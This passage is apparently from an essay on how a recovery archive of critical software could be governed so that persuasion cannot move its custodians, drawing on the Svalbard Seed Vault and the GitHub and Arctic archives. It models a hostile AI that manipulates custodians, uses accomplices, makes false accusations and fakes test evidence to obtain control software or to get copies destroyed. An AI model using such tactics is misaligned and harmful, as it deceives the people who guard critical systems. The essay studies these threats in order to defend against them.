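The Seed Vault's rules protect against one kind of persuasion. NordGen doesn't decide whether a withdrawal is wise, so nobody gains by convincing its staff that farmers will starve without the seeds. An adversary would have to persuade or impersonate the depositor instead. The *Deposit Agreement* has no procedure for checking that a notice is genuine, or that someone claiming to be a depositor's successor is one.

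ICARDA's honest request could easily have looked like a fraud. It came from an organisation that war had driven from its headquarters, and it asked for boxes to go to two countries other than the one they came from. But one of ICARDA's managers went to Svalbard to help arrange the shipment, and *Syrian seeds withdrawn from Arctic 'doomsday vault'* (Keyton, 2015) quotes NordGen's director calling the organisation "our friends in the Middle East". Knowing each other probably gave them much of the assurance that the contract does not provide.

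A forged notice would also do limited harm at Svalbard. Unless the ministry agrees otherwise, depositors must keep duplicates in another genebank and make the seeds available to others, so the boxes contain few secrets.

A recovery archive can't simply copy the rule that only depositors may withdraw. Its founders may be dead when people need it, and those people will probably be strangers to the custodians. Somebody has to judge the strangers' requests, and a persuader can try to influence that judgement.

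Arctic World Archive's *Our Foundation* promises that commercial interests can never take over the archive "except under extraordinary circumstances". It doesn't define those circumstances, and that omission would help a persuader.

### A charter for an imagined archive

The following charter is an illustration that nobody has tested. Imagine that founders in 2027 store clean software with seven custodians in seven towns, and agree on nine clauses:

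1. Each site keeps a complete master copy on film that nobody can rewrite. The open part contains manuals and software that were already public. The restricted part contains control programs for water and power plants, and the designs of the instruments that custodians use to detect tampered machines.
2. Anyone may ask a custodian for a copy of the open part. Only someone who runs a waterworks, a power station or a hospital may ask for a restricted item, and they must come in person with the machine that will run it.
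3. Two custodians test the machine with the archive's own instruments and visit the place that needs the software. Only what they measure and see counts as evidence. Arguments, messages and reports from outside computers don't count, whether they favour release or refusal.
4. Each custodian reads the findings and writes down a decision in ink before hearing anyone else's. Releasing a restricted item takes four votes.
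5. The item then waits ten days. Two other custodians repeat the checks, and nobody discusses the request with the person who made it. The custodians vote again on the tenth day, and an approval lapses a day later.
6. Any custodian may halt a request for seven days, but each request can have only one halt.
7. Custodians release only copies. Nobody may alter, add to, move or destroy a master, connect a vault to a network, or approve a request before it arrives.
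8. If these clauses don't cover a case, custodians may release copies from the open part and nothing else.
9. Changing a clause takes five votes at each of two annual meetings, at least three years apart, with at least three new custodians by the second. Nobody may propose a change while a request is pending.

Physical and cryptographic locks enforce some of the charter's rules. The founders encrypt each restricted item with its own key and split the key into seven paper shares, any four of which can rebuild it. Each of the seven custodians keeps one share of each key in a safe that opens ten days after he starts its clock. Releasing a restricted item therefore takes at least four custodians and ten days. Because the quorum is four out of seven, an adversary has to win over four custodians to get either a release or a refusal.

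Other clauses are only promises that can be broken. Four custodians could skip the second round of checks, and any one of them could burn the film in his own vault.

### Five appeals

#### "People are dying, and your delay will kill more"

An engineer arrives from a town where the waterworks has failed and three people are dying every day. Under clause 5 she has to wait ten days for the control program. She can take the open part home at once, with its instructions for running pumps by hand and making water safe to drink. But if people keep dying at the same rate until she gets the program, 30 will die during the wait.

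Whether the delay is worth 30 lives depends on how much harm a hostile requester could do. Suppose, as before, that the odds of a requester being hostile start at 0.25, and that 60% of honest requesters pass the physical test but only 2% of hostile ones do. Then one hostile requester passes for every 120 honest ones. Suppose also that repeating the checks during the delay catches three-quarters of the hostile requesters who passed the first time. If every honest request were as urgent as this one, the delay would cost 120 × 30 = 3,600 lives for every 0.75 wrongful releases it prevented. It would save lives overall only if a wrongful release killed more than 4,800 people.

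That is conceivable for a program that controls a region's electricity, but hard to believe for one that runs a small town's pumps. This charter is therefore wrong to apply a single delay to all restricted items. The arithmetic leaves out the hostile requests that the delay deters, but including them would not change this conclusion. The founders could have set a separate delay for each item years before anyone was dying.

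The charter also fails if the disaster has closed the roads. Four custodians have to bring their paper shares together, and if only three can travel, the town can't get the program. An emergency exception for a few selected items would help, but it would carry the same risks as any exception.

#### "The founders would have wanted this"

Suppose a sewage works asks for its control program. Clause 2 covers waterworks, power stations and hospitals, and the founders obviously forgot about sewage. The custodians must still refuse, because under clause 3 an argument about what the founders wanted isn't evidence. If they amend the charter to include sewage works, the works will still have to wait at least three years. The drafting mistake could do terrible harm, because in the meantime sewage may flow into a river that people drink from.

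Under this charter, a founder who comes to the vault has no more authority than any other visitor. The founders might accept this because an appeal to their wishes can support almost any request, and they may not be there to contradict it. Consulting a living founder wouldn't solve the problem. At Svalbard, a letter from the depositor is enough to get seeds back, but if the archive's founders kept a similar power, an adversary would need to deceive or imitate only one of them.

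The founders could have avoided this mistake by describing a need instead of listing institutions. "Any plant that serves at least a thousand people" would have covered the sewage works. It would also have covered a data centre that the adversary controls, but clause 3 already requires custodians to visit the site and test the machine, so the broader wording seems worth the risk.

#### "The rules never imagined this"

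Custodians don't need to dispute the claim that the founders failed to foresee a situation, which will often be true. They can agree that the situation is completely new and, under clause 8, still release only the open part. A persuader therefore gains little by proving the claim.

Some unexpected problems also require only copying. If mould attacks the film, custodians can copy its contents onto a better material and leave the master unaltered and in place.

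The charter does much worse if the surprise affects its own tests. Suppose that by 2055 nobody makes a machine with a socket that fits the archive's instruments. Honest requesters then fail clause 3 because nobody can test their machines, and clause 8 doesn't help because clause 3 plainly covers the case. The restricted part stays shut until the custodians amend the charter, so an adversary who wanted it shut wouldn't need to persuade anyone.

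Custodians could hold a rehearsal each year by buying an ordinary machine and running the stored test on it. They would probably then discover an outdated socket while they still had time for a slow amendment. A rehearsal wouldn't help if survivors started building a new kind of machine after the disaster. The charter could leave them without the restricted software for three years, and the founders would have to decide whether that is bad enough to justify an exit.

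#### "The archive is corrupted, so you must destroy it"

Clause 7 forbids destruction, but custodians can investigate the claim. Before sealing the archive, the founders computed a fingerprint for each item, a short number that almost certainly changes if anybody alters the contents. They printed the fingerprints on paper. Custodians can recompute them from the film and compare the results with the printed list and the other six sites. If one site's film differs, they can mark it and use another site's.

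If all seven match, either the claim is false or the corruption was there before the founders sealed the archive. The charter has no good remedy for the second case, in which custodians might keep handing out a compiler that secretly inserts a weakness into every program it produces.

Destroying the masters would still be the wrong response. A written warning attached to each copy would let people decide for themselves, and would do no permanent damage if the claim were false. Some people would ignore a true warning and install the compiler. An adversary could also use false warnings to frighten people away from sound software. The founders forgot to include a clause on who may attach a warning.

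The ban on destruction also depends on a custodian keeping his promise when he is alone with the film, so the number of copies protects the archive more than the ban does. If an AI had a 30% chance of persuading each of the seven custodians to burn his copy, independently of the others, it would have a 92% chance of destroying at least one copy but only a 0.02% chance of destroying all seven.

If an argument convinced every custodian, all seven copies could still be destroyed, so people who aren't custodians should hold some copies too. GitHub has donated duplicates of its 17,000 most popular and most widely used projects to three libraries on three continents. The imagined archive could do the same even with its restricted items, because nobody can read them without four shares of each key. The Arch Mission Foundation put a library etched in nickel on a spacecraft that crashed on the Moon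 in 2019. Its co-founder thinks the library probably survived, possibly in fragments, according to Computer Weekly's *The Billion-Year Archive project*. A library on the Moon is out of reach of a custodian who has been persuaded to destroy it, but also of the survivors of a disaster.

#### "The requester is an impostor, so stay closed"

Cautious custodians will find this appeal easy to believe, since it matches what they already fear and they can comply by doing nothing. Clause 3 gives an accusation no more weight than any other argument. The custodians should release the program if the machine passes both tests and they have seen the broken waterworks for themselves.

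A worried custodian can still halt the request for seven days under clause 6. If the accusation is false, the delay will cause another 21 deaths in the engineer's town. An adversary who wants the archive shut could make the same accusation against every honest requester.

If the accusation is true, the charter may still let the impostor through, because the test checks the machine and reveals very little about its owner. An accomplice could bring a clean machine from a waterworks that really has failed, then hand the program to the AI. Stricter identity checks might not help, because an accomplice can be who she claims to be. She would get only the item she asked for, since each has its own key, but for some items that would be bad enough.

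### Why release only copies?

Weights and measures provide a precedent for keeping masters apart from working copies. The metre and the kilogram once had physical masters, kept in a vault near Paris. Under BIPM's *The Metre Convention and Annexed Regulations*, the rules of the international bureau that looked after them, opening the vault took three keys, one each held by the director of the French national archives, the president of an international committee and the bureau's director. The bureau's director could enter only with a resolution from the committee and one of its members present. For ordinary comparisons, the bureau used only standards of the kind it supplied to governments as copies.

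Software is easier to copy than seeds or a metal standard, so a software archive can release a complete copy and still keep everything it holds. When ICARDA withdrew a box of seeds from Svalbard, by contrast, the vault no longer had those seeds until ICARDA grew and returned new ones. ICARDA left about two-thirds of its deposit there during the first round of withdrawals, so an accident to the shipment would not have destroyed the whole deposit.

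Custodians can be less sure when they release only a copy. Suppose, as before, that a wrongful release does 100 units of harm and a wrongful refusal does 10. Suppose also that damage to the master accounts for 90 of those 100 units, and the adversary reading it accounts for the other 10. Under the earlier rule for weighing the two mistakes, custodians need to be 91% sure before they put the master at risk. If they release only a copy, a wrongful release does 10 units of harm, so they need to be just over 50% sure.

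The lower threshold also makes it harder for an adversary to keep the archive shut, because they must lower a well-informed custodian's confidence to 50% instead of 90%. Custodians can therefore say yes to many more honest people and still do less harm when they are wrong.

#### When a copy is as dangerous as the original

Keeping the master intact doesn't help if the harm comes from reading the contents. An adversary with the designs of the archive's test instruments could practise until its own machines passed the tests, which would make the custodians' main source of evidence worthless. For such contents, custodians would still need to be 91% sure.

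The custodians could refuse to release the designs of their testing instruments to anybody, and instead take the instruments to people who need machines tested. An adversary would learn less from watching a test than from reading the designs. But seven custodians can't test a whole country's machines, so many people would wait a long time or go without.

Control programs are in between. An engineer needs one to run her waterworks, so a visit from a custodian isn't enough. But if a hundred towns rebuild from the same program, they share its mistakes, and an adversary with one copy can search it for a flaw to exploit in all of them. Software can contain serious flaws even if nobody has tampered with it, as GitHub acknowledges about its frozen snapshot.

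Custodians therefore need a way to supply repairs without altering the master copy. They could store repairs separately, label each with its author and date, and let recipients choose which to install. A persuader might still get a malicious repair added, but anyone who distrusted it could use the master copy without it.

Someone could also alter a copy in transit after it leaves the vault, so the recipient has to use a machine she trusts to compare the copy's fingerprint with the printed list. If founders distribute thousands of printed lists before any disaster, an adversary will struggle to replace them all.

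### Should founders publish the rules?

Publishing the charter lets honest people know in advance what to do. If it were unpublished, the engineer might travel for three days before learning that she should have brought her machine.

Publishing the charter also lets an adversary learn that a persuasive speech to a custodian won't count as evidence, which may discourage it from trying. But the adversary also learns what might work instead. It could recruit somebody who runs a real waterworks, or frighten one custodian into calling a seven-day halt. It would therefore have reason to put less effort into argument and more into false evidence and delay. The founders should probably welcome that change if their tests are hard to fake.

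Custodians don't have to publish everything. The contract for Svalbard is public, and Reuters reported roughly how many boxes ICARDA wanted and what was in them, but the shipments were secret. A Crop Trust official told Keyton that he didn't want the publicity "taken by someone for different purposes". NordGen has since stopped admitting journalists and depositors to the vault, after a new risk assessment.

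The imagined archive could likewise publish all nine clauses but conceal which custodians will make the checks and when they will travel. It could also choose its tests unpredictably. Suppose the founders prepare ten tests and an adversary learns to fake seven. If custodians always use the same three, the adversary can make sure it learns to fake those. If they draw three by lot for each request, the adversary passes all three only 29% of the time (7/10 × 6/9 × 5/8).

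If the archive is kept secret, people may also forget it exists. GitHub worries about this more than about whether its film will last. In 2022 it put the reels in a huge steel vault covered with etched art so that people who find it centuries from now will at least know it matters, as GitHub's *If you don’t make it beautiful, it’s for sure doomed* explains.

Publication also makes the charter harder to forge. A persuader could present the seven custodians with a convincing "revised edition" and claim that the founders approved it. If hundreds of libraries have the original, a custodian can check the new version against a library's copy. Publishing a draft before sealing the archive also gives outsiders a chance to find mistakes in the charter.
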